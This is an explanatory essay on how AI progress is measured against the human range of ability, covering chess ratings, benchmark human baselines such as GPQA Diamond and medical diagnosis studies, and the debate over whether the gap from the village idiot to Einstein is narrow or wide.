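# AI and the range of human ability: measuring progress up to and beyond the best human expert

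## What does it mean for AI to cross the human range?

The human range on a task runs from a stated low human reference point, usually a beginner's performance, up to the performance of the best human. The best human performance is the highest by any one person at a stated date and with stated tools. An AI system enters the range when it first matches that low point. It crosses the range, and becomes superhuman at the task, when it outperforms the best human. Forecasters measure AI progress against this range because it lets them put dates on an otherwise vague question.

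To compare AI progress with the human range, a forecaster picks a task and a scale that scores both people and machines, marks the levels of a beginner, a typical practitioner and the best human, and then plots each year's strongest AI system. Chess is the usual example because players have had numerical ratings for decades. The research group AI Impacts, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), puts a beginner at about 800 on the Elo scale, an average player at 1500, a professional at 2200 and the best human at 2882. Computers took about 49 years to get from the beginner's level to the best human's. In the board game Go, they took more than 30 years, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). The same kind of chart exists for general AI models. According to *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta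 Stone*, these models passed average people on technical and scientific tests in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025.

Even the top of the human range depends on the date. Magnus Carlsen reached a chess rating of 2882 in May 2014, which Guinness World Records lists as the highest any player has attained. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) shows him still leading the world in December 2026, but with 2804. A newcomer that earned 2850 that month would have outrated every current player but fallen short of the record.

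### What each scale keeps and loses

The simplest scale is a raw score, such as the percentage of questions a test-taker gets right. It is easy to compute and explain, but it has a ceiling, and a one-point gain near the ceiling can represent a much larger increase in skill than a one-point gain in the middle. The rating regulations of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), include a table that converts a player's percentage score against an opponent into a difference in strength. Moving from 50% to 51% adds 7 rating points to the difference, while moving from 98% to 99% adds 88. At 100%, the table lists 800 by convention, but the regulations describe the difference as "necessarily indeterminate". A player who wins every game might be somewhat stronger than the opponent or enormously stronger, and a perfect exam score is ambiguous in the same way.

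Rank order is a person's place when everyone in a field is sorted by ability. Because it needs no units, it is robust but doesn't show how large the gaps between people are. In March 2026 Carlsen was 30 rating points ahead of Hikaru Nakamura, according to the list in *Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List* (2026). By December his lead was 12 points, over both Nakamura and Fabiano Caruana. Carlsen ranked first both times, and a chess program hundreds of points stronger than all of them would also rank first.

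A percentile is the share of a stated population that a person outperforms, so it has the same weakness. It also hides differences in ability at the top of the field. On FIDE's July 2015 list, a little over 10,000 active players were rated at least 2200, and 44 of them were rated at least 2700. All 44 were in the top 0.5 percent of that group, although the strongest, at 2853, was rated about 150 points above the weakest.

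Percentiles also depend on who is in the population. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, object that AI researchers often base "human level" on whichever people were easy to recruit, such as graduate students or crowdworkers. They propose measuring success across the whole world population on a logarithmic scale. If a share p of all people can solve a problem, its level is −log(p), initially in base 10. A problem that one person in a thousand can solve is at level 3, and one that only one in a million can solve is at level 6. This scale shows differences at the top that percentiles compress. With about eight billion people alive, the human range still ends just under level 10, where only one person can solve the problem.

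Nobody has tested the world population, so Romero and colleagues had language models extrapolate from the people who did sit the tests. They checked the method by having the models predict a full sample's success rate from that of a subgroup. The average error was 3 to 4 percentage points on a set of reasoning puzzles but 12 to 16 on TIMSS, an international school test of mathematics and science. The difficulty levels came from an earlier framework, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), whose designers meant one step to represent the same increase on every ability. The steps turned out to be uneven. After calibration, one step up divided the estimated share of people who succeed by about 5 for knowledge and by about 32 for volume, which is roughly the amount of material a task involves.

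A standard deviation (SD) is a unit of spread in a population. In a normal distribution (a bell curve), about 84% of people fall below one SD above the mean, and about 99.9% fall below three. Measuring in SDs preserves the size of gaps between scores, and the scale extends past the best human, so a score could be ten SDs above the mean. But the number of SDs in a gap depends on the reference group. Skill varies much less among grandmasters than among chess players in general, so the same gap in skill is more SDs when measured against grandmasters.

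People can calculate an SD figure from measured scores or infer it from rarity, for example by assuming that an ability found in one person in 32,000 must lie four SDs above the mean. Figures inferred from rarity can mislead because they reflect only rank order. By this method, the best of eight billion people is always about 6.3 SDs above the mean, however large or small their lead over the runner-up.

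Elo ratings, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, come from wins and losses. A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the standard formula, as *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (2026) sets it out in equivalent form, is:

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

If one player leads by 200 points, 10^(−200/400) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76, so the stronger player should score about 76 points from 100 games. After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant times the difference between the actual and expected results. FIDE sets that constant at 10 for top players. A 200-point favourite therefore gains about 2.4 rating points by winning and drops about 7.6 by losing.

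Elo is useful for comparing AI with humans because a 200-point gap implies the same expected score anywhere on the scale, and the scale has no built-in maximum. But it has no natural zero, so a player rated 2800 is not "twice as good" as one rated 1400. Ratings also describe results only within a particular pool of players who meet one another, directly or through intermediaries. The full human range in chess, from 800 to 2882, is 2,082 points. For a gap that large, the formula predicts that the beginner would score about six points in a million games against the top player. Nobody has tested this prediction, which depends on combining a little over ten 200-point gaps, and the errors in each gap add up.

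By 2023 lower-rated players were scoring better against stronger ones than their ratings predicted. The FIDE statistician Jeff Sonas proposed a correction, which took effect in March 2024. The University at Buffalo course notes *CSE702 Week 2+* describe it as compressing ratings between 1000 and 2000 into the range from 1400 to 2000. A player rated 1000 moved to 1400 without any improvement in play, and the gap between that player and Carlsen's record rating shrank by more than a fifth. FIDE no longer publishes ratings under 1400, so a beginner at 800 does not appear on its current list.

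### Wide on one scale, narrow on another

The Buffalo notes also let us compare two scales for the same players, rating and average error per move. A strong chess program evaluates the position after the best move and after the move actually played, and the difference, in pawns, is the player's error. The notes reduce errors in lopsided positions, where mistakes matter less. For the September 2024 Chess Olympiad, average error per move was close to a linear function of rating: 0.3549 − 0.0001114 × rating.

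At a rating of 1400, the average error is 0.20 of a pawn per move. At 2882, slightly beyond the strongest players in the data, it is 0.03. A weak tournament player and the best human therefore differ by only about a sixth of a pawn per move. That difference corresponds to 1,482 Elo points, and the Elo formula predicts that the weaker player would score about one point in 5,000 games.

A small difference in error per move can produce a large difference in results, because errors accumulate over a game. In *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, Regan (2012) estimates that a chess game contains about 30 important decisions, and gives average errors of 0.088 for players rated 2200 and 0.057 for players rated 2700. Over 30 decisions that gap adds up to roughly one pawn, which is enough for the stronger player to expect about 95% of the points. A forecaster who measures AI by its error per step may therefore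 report a narrow human range on a task where someone who measures finished results would report a very wide one.

### Width, time and resources

People often confuse three quantities when discussing the human range. Its width is a difference in performance, which depends on the people being compared and the scale used to measure them. The crossing time is how many years AI takes to cover that difference. The resources are the computing power, money and research effort that developers use to do it. AI can cross a wide range quickly if these resources grow fast, or take decades to cross a narrow one if hardly anyone is working on it.

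Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of chess and Go programs that pull these apart.

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Elo points gained per year | 37.6 | 84 |
| Growth in computing power per year | 38% | about 100% |
| Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power | 242 | 246 |

Go programs improved more than twice as fast per year as chess programs, but each tenfold increase in computing power went with nearly the same gain in both games. Go programs improved faster mostly because their developers added computing power faster. It doubled every year in Go, so a tenfold increase took a little over three years. In chess it grew 38% a year, so a tenfold increase took about seven. The Go results are less certain because Thompson and colleagues had to infer Elo ratings from Go's ranking system, and because computing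 power accounts for 49% of the variation in performance in Go, against 88% in chess.

At 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, crossing the 2,082-point human range in chess would take between eight and nine tenfold increases. The amount needed can also fall. Thompson and colleagues cite a test in which a modern chess program, running on an ordinary 1994 personal computer, would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion whom IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat in the 1990s. The human range had not changed, but better methods had made the same performance possible with far less computing power.

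The distinction between performance and development effort matters for a long-running argument about the pace of AI. Because human brains are all built much alike, some writers infer that it must take little engineering effort to get from a mediocre human mind to a brilliant one, however large the gap in performance looks to us. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* separates the two for this reason and questions the inference. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but an engineer learns little from that about how hard the machine would be to improve.

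### Why the crossing time matters

If crossing the human range takes little effort, AI will do it quickly, and most forecasters want to estimate how long the crossing will take. The crossing time is roughly the period in which AI is useful at a task and experts can still check its work. Below the range, few people would give the task to AI. Within it, a system can do work that employers now pay people for, and someone better at the task can still find the mistakes and judge how serious they are. Once the system surpasses the best human, nobody is better at the task than it is. A crossing of 49 years gives a profession a whole working lifetime to adapt, but by the dates given earlier, AI went from the level of average people to that of domain experts on technical tests in about three years.

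That period has no sharp beginning or end. The person checking is rarely the best in the world. An average chess player, rated 1500, loses the ability to correct a program's moves nearly 1,400 points before the record holder does, so for most users the period ends early. On other tasks it may hardly end at all, because anyone who knows the rules can recognise checkmate, and proof-checking software can confirm a mathematical proof that no person could have found. The top of the human range matters most where only an expert can tell good work from bad and it takes a long time to find out who was right, as with a long-term investment plan or the design of a research programme.

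## Who sets the bottom and the top of the range on a task?

In chess, a rating list identifies the best human player. Most tasks have no such list, so researchers comparing an AI system with people have to choose whom to test and report those people's score as the human baseline. That choice can move the bottom or the top of the human range, so whether the same system counts as "human-level" can depend on who took the test.

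CheXNet, a 2017 model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, outperformed three of the four radiologists its developers compared it with. Fewer than 1% of people are radiologists, so the model was better at the task than about 99% of humanity and perhaps better than three quarters of the specialists. That doesn't make it superhuman. If only one radiologist could still beat it, it would fall short of the best human, and if that radiologist then retired, it would be better than every practising radiologist but not the best ever. Four radiologists are also too few to show how the model compares with the whole profession, because a system exactly as good as the median radiologist would beat at least three out of four chosen at random about 31% of the time.

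A comparison of AI with people can consider effort as well as performance. OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy, while the average crowdworker gets about 64% on comparable puzzles. But o3 attempted each puzzle 1,024 times, at a cost of roughly $3,000 per puzzle, and a person can solve one for about $5. A forecaster who cares about what is possible will count that as a win for the AI, but an employer would not.

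One response is to drop the word "superhuman" and ask narrower questions, such as when an AI-written book will first reach a bestseller list. That seems right for most tasks. The word is still useful where every reasonable definition gives the same answer, as in chess today.

### Which people, and how many

Test designers disagree even about where the bottom of the range is. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends using a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same conditions as the AI. It specifies adults with this education because real-world tasks draw on knowledge that people usually gain by adulthood and through schooling. For *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at choosing experiments, the designers instead set the low reference point by writing a deliberately weak submission for each task, which any serious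 attempt should beat.

*TasteVal* sets the top of the range with an unusually demanding procedure. It recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience, many from leading laboratories, and paid each to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before starting. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same computing and time budgets, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

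Still, the better of two people is usually far below the best in the world. If ability follows a bell curve, the better of two people drawn at random from a group is on average about 0.6 standard deviations above the group's mean. The best of ten is about 1.5 above it, and the best of a hundred about 2.5. A researcher can therefore raise the apparent top of the human range just by testing more people.

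Many baselines rest on even fewer people. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which produced the Rosetta Stone analysis described earlier, collected the human scores that benchmark developers report. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the top score of 90% came from one three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the lower score of 40% came from one computer science PhD student. The expert score of 89.8% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, is an estimate by the benchmark's creators.

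Human scores also depend on whether people work alone. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the Policy Lab lists a human score of 35%. This is the share of problems solved by at least one team at an event where about 40 strong undergraduates and subject experts had internet access and four and a half hours. No single team necessarily scored that high. On ARC-AGI, the Policy Lab lists 77% for individual crowdworkers and 98% for a panel, where a puzzle counted as solved if at least two participants solved part of it. A large enough panel is almost guaranteed to score near 100% on puzzles like these, whatever the ability of its typical member.

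### How language benchmarks got their human scores

The first wave of "superhuman" language systems, around 2019 to 2023, had to beat crowdworkers, a much lower bar than the one set for the chess program Deep Blue, which had to beat Kasparov. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined how those crowdworkers had produced their scores. It focused on SuperGLUE, a collection of ten language-understanding tasks, and SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. The best systems beat the human baseline on six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks, and on the second version of SQuAD the human baseline had dropped to 30th place on the leaderboard.

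The workers were poorly paid and had little time. Those on the first version of SQuAD earned $9 an hour and were advised to finish five questions in two minutes, or 24 seconds each. On ReCoRD, a SuperGLUE task about news passages, average pay was $3.60 an hour. People who rush through questions for low pay will make avoidable mistakes, and the benchmark then records those mistakes as the limit of human ability.

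People and systems also answered different numbers of questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the systems answered every question, while the human score of 89% came from a random sample of 100, about 3% of the total. A score of 89% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about six points. The best system scored 92.4%, which is within that margin.

The method of combining answers also mattered. On WiC, a task about word meanings, the human score of 80% is an average of individual scores. On most of the other tasks, it is the accuracy of a majority vote, often among five workers. If five people are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. In practice, people make some of the same errors, so the gain is smaller, but the two kinds of score still aren't directly comparable.

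Declerck and colleagues also found errors in the answer keys. A system trained on thousands of similar examples can learn whatever pattern produced the mistaken answers, whereas a person who answers correctly loses the point. The systems' lead on these tests was therefore weak evidence about the top of the human range, because it came partly from comparison with hurried people and partly from skill at reproducing the key.

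Reporting has not improved much since. According to the Policy Lab's summary, Wei and colleagues concluded in a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning that existing human baselines are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support robust comparisons with AI. They drew up a checklist for better ones. Later, *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports for 101 benchmarks that test models on images and text. Only 49 gave any human baseline, and just one of those stated a time limit for the people who took the test. For the other 48, readers cannot tell how long people had for each question.

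### GPQA Diamond and the effect of choosing questions

GPQA is a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its creators wanted questions that a clever person could not answer by searching the web. Specialists wrote the questions. Two other experts in the question's field and three highly skilled people from other fields then tried to answer each one. The non-experts had unrestricted web access and, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

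Most comparisons with AI use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. The reported human scores are:

| Who answered | All submitted questions | Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who checked the questions | 65% | 81.2% |
| Experts recruited later by OpenAI | – | 69.7% |
| Skilled non-experts | 34% | 21.9% |
| Expected from guessing | 25% | 25% |

The gap between experts and non-experts who checked the questions grows from 31 points in the first column to 59 in the second. The increase comes from the choice of questions, not from any change in what either group knew. The creators kept the questions that experts tended to get right and non-experts tended to get wrong, and scored both groups on those.

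This also explains how skilled people with web access could do worse than guessing. A question entered Diamond only if at most one of its three non-experts had answered it correctly. If all three had guessed on every question, they would have averaged 25% before the selection. Each question would have had a 27/64 chance of no correct guesses and the same chance of exactly one, so half of the selected questions would have no correct guesses and half would have one out of three, for an average of 16.7%. The actual non-experts scored 21.9%, which is better than guessers would have done under the same selection, and a new group of non-experts would probably score higher.

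Tempting wrong answers may also have played a part. Land and Bikel (2026) point out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that accuracy on a question can fall below chance when AI models systematically favor a wrong option. The same can happen with people.

The expert score has a similar problem. The creators admitted a question to Diamond if both experts answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Under this rule the experts' score could not have fallen below 50%, however hard the questions were. If the 81.2% is an average over both experts, about 38% of the Diamond questions were ones that only one expert got right. *Sanity Checks* describes the rule as requiring both experts to have answered correctly, but that would have made their score 100%.

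A new group of experts, whose answers didn't affect which questions were selected, is a better guide. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes recruiting people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, and the Policy Lab attributes the 69.7% to them. (*GPQA*, a page in the British government's collection of AI tests, credits the same figure to the benchmark's original paper, so the figure's origin is a little uncertain.) Removing the selection effect should lower the score from 81.2%, though the two groups may also have differed in motivation or in how well their specialties matched the questions.

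The choice of baseline determined whether OpenAI's o1 model had passed human experts in September 2024. Its score of 77.3% on a single attempt beat the experts OpenAI recruited but not those who checked the questions. OpenAI cautioned that the result did not make o1 more capable than someone with a PhD in all respects. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists a top score of 95.45% as of September 2026, so the choice of baseline now affects only the date when AI passed the experts. Neither human figure is the best individual's score, which would mark the top of the range on Diamond.

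### Which doctors set the top?

Choosing the people who set the range is harder in medicine, because different doctors do different jobs. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, order tests and debate before settling on an answer. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, against 36% for generalist physicians. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

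The physicians' 36% depends heavily on what they could look up. On the same 304 cases, physicians scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet search, according to 박 (2026) in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report on the study. For the earlier version of the test, King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that MAI-DxO diagnosed up to 85% of cases, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. Those physicians were 21 American and British generalists who scored 19.9% without search engines, colleagues or textbooks, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. Between the two announcements, the AI's advantage shrank from more than four times to 2.3 times, almost entirely because the physicians had better tools.

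박 also relays an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that in a real hospital, specialists or teams of doctors handle cases this difficult. The objection is strong if the claim is that MAI-DxO exceeds the best human. The journal selects hard cases, and in many of them the correct diagnosis is known only because the patient's own doctors eventually worked it out as a group.

But it isn't obvious which specialist should have taken the test. The 304 cases cover many fields, and a heart specialist might do very well on the cardiac cases and badly on the rest. The best single person on the whole set could be an exceptional generalist. A fairer top might be the right specialist for each case, or a panel with several specialties, but then the standard is a group of people rather than the best human. Microsoft's comparison is the useful one for a patient whose only realistic option is a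 general practitioner. It shows that the system is much better than generalists with references, but it doesn't measure how far the system is from the top of the range.

### The top moves

Even a well-chosen baseline goes out of date, because people learn from machines. Chess has the best long-run data on this, though not in its Elo ratings, which would not change if everyone improved by the same amount.

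Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, judged the moves instead. For each year from 1985 to 2021, they took the 20 highest-rated players in the world, the top 20 under age 20 and the top 20 over 65. They collected these players' tournament games, excluding fast chess, the first ten moves (which strong players know by heart) and everything after move 60. This gave them more than 11.6 million decisions, half by the chosen players and half by their opponents. They compared every move with the choice of Stockfish 16, a program rated above 3550. Their main measure, accuracy, is a percentage that reaches 100 when a player always picks the program's move, and it largely ignores slips in games that are already decided.

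The best players' accuracy changed little until the mid-1990s, rose gradually until the early 2010s and then levelled off. Across the years, it had a correlation of 0.75 with the strength of the best program available to players. From 1995 to 2010, when programs overtook people, the share of moves on which the top 20 matched Stockfish rose by only about 2 percentage points. The juniors' accuracy jumped sharply around 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet were reaching them in their formative years. The neural-network programs of the late 2010s had no visible effect on the best players, whose accuracy dipped in 2020 and 2021. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that faster time controls and the pandemic may have caused the dip.

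A correlation between two things that both rose for decades is weak evidence that one caused the other, and Bilalić and colleagues call their own case largely circumstantial. The research they review on Go is more convincing. After a free program based on deep learning came out in 2017, the quality of players' moves rose by about two percentage points in less than two years. Players serving in the Korean army at the time, who had no access to such programs, did not improve significantly.

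They also cite a study of the 1980s, when West German chess players could buy chess computers and Soviet players mostly could not. The West Germans improved more, but only players weaker than the computers benefited. If that holds generally, the top of the human range will change little until AI reaches it, then start to rise.

When the best human performance on a task improves over time, the date when AI matches it depends on which human record is used. Bilalić and colleagues put the best human chess rating at 2720 in 1985, for Kasparov, and at 2872 in 2013, for Carlsen. Their list of programs leaves out machines such as Deep Blue that players could not train with. The best program on that list reached about 2720 in 2002 and about 2872 in 2006, so using Carlsen's rating instead of Kasparov's makes the date four years later. This no longer matters in chess, because the best programs are now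 some 700 points ahead and human gains are tiny by comparison. It matters more on tasks where AI has only just matched the best humans.

Tools can raise the top of the range much faster than learning does. The physicians in the MAI-DxO study gained 14 points from textbooks and a search engine. *TasteVal* let its experts use an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, to write code, but not to plan experiments or interpret results. Without that rule, the human baseline would rise with every new model, and the comparison would be between AI with a human partner and AI alone.

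### What a baseline has to state

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had and how the developers recruited them. It also asks developers to describe the testing conditions and the resources people could use, and to report any differences between the human test and the AI's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another point of reference.

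The cases above suggest that the report should also state pay and time limits, which affect how hard people try, along with the date and which AI tools people had. It should give the best individual score next to the average, and keep both separate from any score that pools several people's answers. If people's answers were used to select the questions, as with GPQA Diamond, the baseline should come from a different group.

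A claim in this form is longer but much harder to misread. For MAI-DxO, it might begin, "In 2026, on 304 very hard published cases, the system diagnosed 83% correctly, and generalist physicians with textbooks and internet search diagnosed 36%." To place that 83% within the human range, a reader would also want the scores of the best single physician and of a hospital team with the same information.

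## How wide is the human range?

Once researchers have chosen whose scores mark the bottom and the top of the human range on a task, they can measure the gap between them on that task's scale. The long-running dispute is about whether, for ability in general, the gap between the least and the most able people is small compared with the distance AI had to cover to reach the least able. If it is, some writers argue, AI should pass through the human range very quickly.

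### The village idiot and Einstein

The case for a narrow range comes mostly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of advanced AI, who argues from evolutionary biology. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, imagines an adaptation that needs ten genes to work. If half the population has each gene, independently of the others, only one individual in 1,024 has all ten, so natural selection can hardly favour the adaptation. Complex machinery can therefore evolve only from parts that nearly every member of the species already has. One robin may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. Yudkowsky concludes that all people share one brain design and that intelligence tests measure small variations within it, which he likens to "millimeter height differences among a species of giants".

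Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* illustrated this with a well-known diagram. It shows a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left and a great deal of empty space to the right. He contrasted this with the scale people imagine in everyday life, which runs from the village idiot to Einstein. Both men have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he thought a chimpanzee couldn't tell them apart. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had disagreed when he saw the diagram in 2006, saying Einstein belonged "way off on the right".

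The essay doesn't predict how long AI will take to get from one point to the next. Such a prediction requires a further assumption, that a short distance in brain design takes a short time to engineer. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a 2017 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Slate Star Codex, illustrates what would follow. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might reach the level of an average person on January 1, 2040, and Einstein's level the next day.

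The philosopher Nick Bostrom adopted the comparison in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a chapter on how fast a human-level AI might become superintelligent. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises the chapter. Bostrom thought it would almost certainly take longer to build a machine with the general ability of a village idiot than to improve that machine until it was much smarter than any human. He expected AI to go far beyond people partly because developers can copy it, edit it and give it more memory or processing power, which they can't readily do with a brain. His comparison doesn't specify how long either step will take.

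Soon after Yudkowsky published the picture, Anna Salamon pointed out in a comment on the blog Overcoming Bias that the line could measure either how much design effort a mind requires or how much that mind can accomplish. If it measures design effort, the gap between chimpanzees and humans is clearly far larger than the gap between any two people, because the genetic differences took so much longer to evolve. This is less obvious if it measures accomplishment, since Einstein produced new physics and neither the village idiot nor the chimpanzee produced any.

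Yudkowsky conceded that his claim was less obvious on the second scale, but he doubted that the two scales would diverge much. He replied that anyone can put Einstein far ahead by choosing a scale such as the number of times a mind has invented general relativity. He also argued that accomplishments depend on circumstances. An Einstein locked in an asylum would achieve far less than an identical Einstein free to do physics. This is a good objection to ranking people by their careers, but it has less force against the tests AI developers mostly use, which give everyone the same questions and the same time.

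### Similar designs, different performance

AI Impacts challenged the inference from similar brain designs to a short engineering time. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) imagines a yard of rocket cars that look nearly identical, though some can travel at hundreds of miles per hour and others can barely crawl. The owner, who is building a car from scratch, concludes from their similarity that the homemade car will be very fast soon after it reaches two miles per hour.

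The conclusion is wrong because two machines can perform equally badly but need very different amounts of work to perform well. A rocket car may be slow just because its fuel tank is broken. It already contains nearly all the design work of a fast one, and a mechanic could fix it in an afternoon. A homemade car that moves at the same speed contains almost none of that work, and could take two centuries to catch up. Grace adds the extreme case of a dead person, whose brain can closely resemble a living one. AI surpassed the performance of dead people long ago, but that gave nobody reason to think it was about to overtake the living.

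Small defects could explain much of the variation among people. Each generation acquires new mutations, and natural selection gradually removes those that harm the brain. The balance between mutation and selection determines how widely ability is spread, regardless of how hard it would be to improve the brain's design. Grace allows that the spread would be more informative if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a small improvement.

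This reply removes a reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, but it gives no reason to expect a slow crossing. It also depends on which car a weak AI system resembles. If developers can make the system much better by training the same design with more computing power, it is closer to the damaged rocket car, because they already know how to fix it. If every improvement needs a new idea, it is closer to the homemade car.

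### How much do people differ?

AI Impacts also disputed the claim that people perform nearly alike, using measures on which the differences are large.

| What varies | Size of the difference |
|---|---|
| Output of scientists in one laboratory | Top researchers often at least 10 times the least productive |
| Productivity of programmers | About 10 times, though researchers dispute this |
| Scores in one Putnam mathematics competition | A third of entrants scored 0; one scored 100 |
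| Effort needed to pass high school classes | Some people work 10 times harder than others |
| Speed over 100 metres, best against mediocre runners | 2 times |
| Speed over a mile, best against mediocre runners | 4 times |
| Height | About 4 times at the extremes, commonly 1.5 times |

The figure for scientists comes from a 1957 study by the physicist William Shockley. Everyone in the first three rows was already skilled enough to be in the field, so the range across all people should be wider. AI Impacts adds that machines took decades to cross the human range in checkers, as they had in chess and Go.

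The large differences in these results don't imply equally large differences in any underlying ability, because results often depend on several abilities whose effects can multiply. A scientist who is 2.5 times as good as a colleague at each of finding problems, solving them and finishing papers could produce about 16 times as much (2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 ≈ 15.6). In 1935, the psychologist David Wechsler compared people near the top and bottom of a group of a thousand on simpler capacities, such as running speed, and found that the best were often only two or three times as good as the worst. AI Impacts says it is unclear how much of the variation in its examples comes from general ability, as opposed to learning or non-cognitive skills.

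The Putnam scores are also hard to interpret because the problems are so difficult that many good students solve none of them. The scores can't distinguish those students from one another or from someone who has never studied mathematics. They show a wide gap at the top because the exam's designers intended it to identify the best students.

Yudkowsky's picture compares people with animals, which none of the rows does. A psychology experiment from the 1960s made that comparison using a task in which subjects picked the odd one out from a set of objects. Monkeys needed 1,470 trials to learn it, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the best humans 138. The children needed 710 fewer trials than the monkeys and 622 more than the best humans, so the two gaps look about equal. But the children learned about twice as fast as the monkeys, while the best humans learned 5.5 times as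 fast as the children. Even with the same subjects and task, then, how wide the human range looks depends on whether one uses differences or ratios. One small experiment can't settle how wide the range is, and young children are a poor stand-in for adults of low ability.

### Calculation, driving and other tests of the theories

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw AI Impacts' data on games. In 2017 he considered several explanations of how both could be right. The first, harmful mutations, did not satisfy him. He wrote that they might explain why people differ, but that the gap between a mouse and an average person still seemed immeasurably larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein.

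Alexander's next idea was that people use brains built for one purpose to do something else. Catching a ball requires the brain to do complicated calculations in milliseconds, but most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. He compares this to a child whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only Minecraft. When she needs a calculator, she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it does a couple of operations per second. Most people may do arithmetic and play chess in this roundabout way, while prodigies who multiply ten-digit numbers may have found a way to use more of the brain's computing power. The human range would then be wide on these tasks, because most people do them so poorly, and narrow on tasks the brain evolved to do.

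Calculation fits this theory well. Driving is a counterexample, but a weaker one than Alexander thought in 2017. Brains evolved to recognise objects and move around them, so AI should have crossed the human range in driving quickly. Alexander had the impression that self-driving cars had instead been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best. But his examples of bad drivers are drunk people and untrained children, who drive badly because of alcohol or lack of practice. They resemble Grace's rocket car with the broken fuel tank, and they are little evidence of how much sober, experienced drivers differ.

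Alexander also used driving to suggest that a system could be in the human range only on average. Self-driving cars already had faster reflexes than people and didn't get lost, but they coped worse with ice or animals on the road. This explains how a system can cross the human range slowly even when no single ability is slow to improve. A car becomes a passable driver once it handles ordinary roads, but it can't surpass the best drivers until its developers have fixed its worst weaknesses, which may take years longer. Calculation involves few separate skills, and machines went quickly from useless at it to far better than any person.

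Alexander still found it suspicious that a mixture of very good and very bad abilities so often averaged out to near human level. The Slate Star Codex commenter alexsloat gave a good answer. People hold contests between humans and computers only where both have a chance. Nobody stages a match at compiling spreadsheets, which the computer would win easily, or at political glad-handing, which it would have lost. The debate is therefore mostly about tasks on which AI happened to be passing through the human range slowly enough for people to notice.

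Alexander thought the data best fitted the explanation that the human range really is enormous, because humans are so far beyond other animals. He imagined a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. On this scale everyone is still much smarter than a chimpanzee, but the human range covers three quarters of the distance from zero to Einstein. A project that took five years to reach chimpanzee level would, at the same rate, need another 45 to reach Einstein's.

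Alexander invented those scores, and his attempt to support them with brain sizes is weak. In a sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread of 450. Alexander judged this about equal to the gap between the smallest of these brains and a chimpanzee's. But he puts chimpanzee brains at 275 to 500 cubic centimetres, which makes that gap at least 550. Brain volume also has a correlation of only about one third with intelligence in people, so it accounts for about a ninth of the variation. And a theory that the human range is wide for every ability has trouble explaining why machines crossed it quickly in calculation.

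Alexander acknowledges that if the theory is right, the short time in which evolution produced the whole human range suggests that intelligence is easy to scale up once the basic design works. AI's slow crossing of that range in chess would then be a poor guide to general AI.

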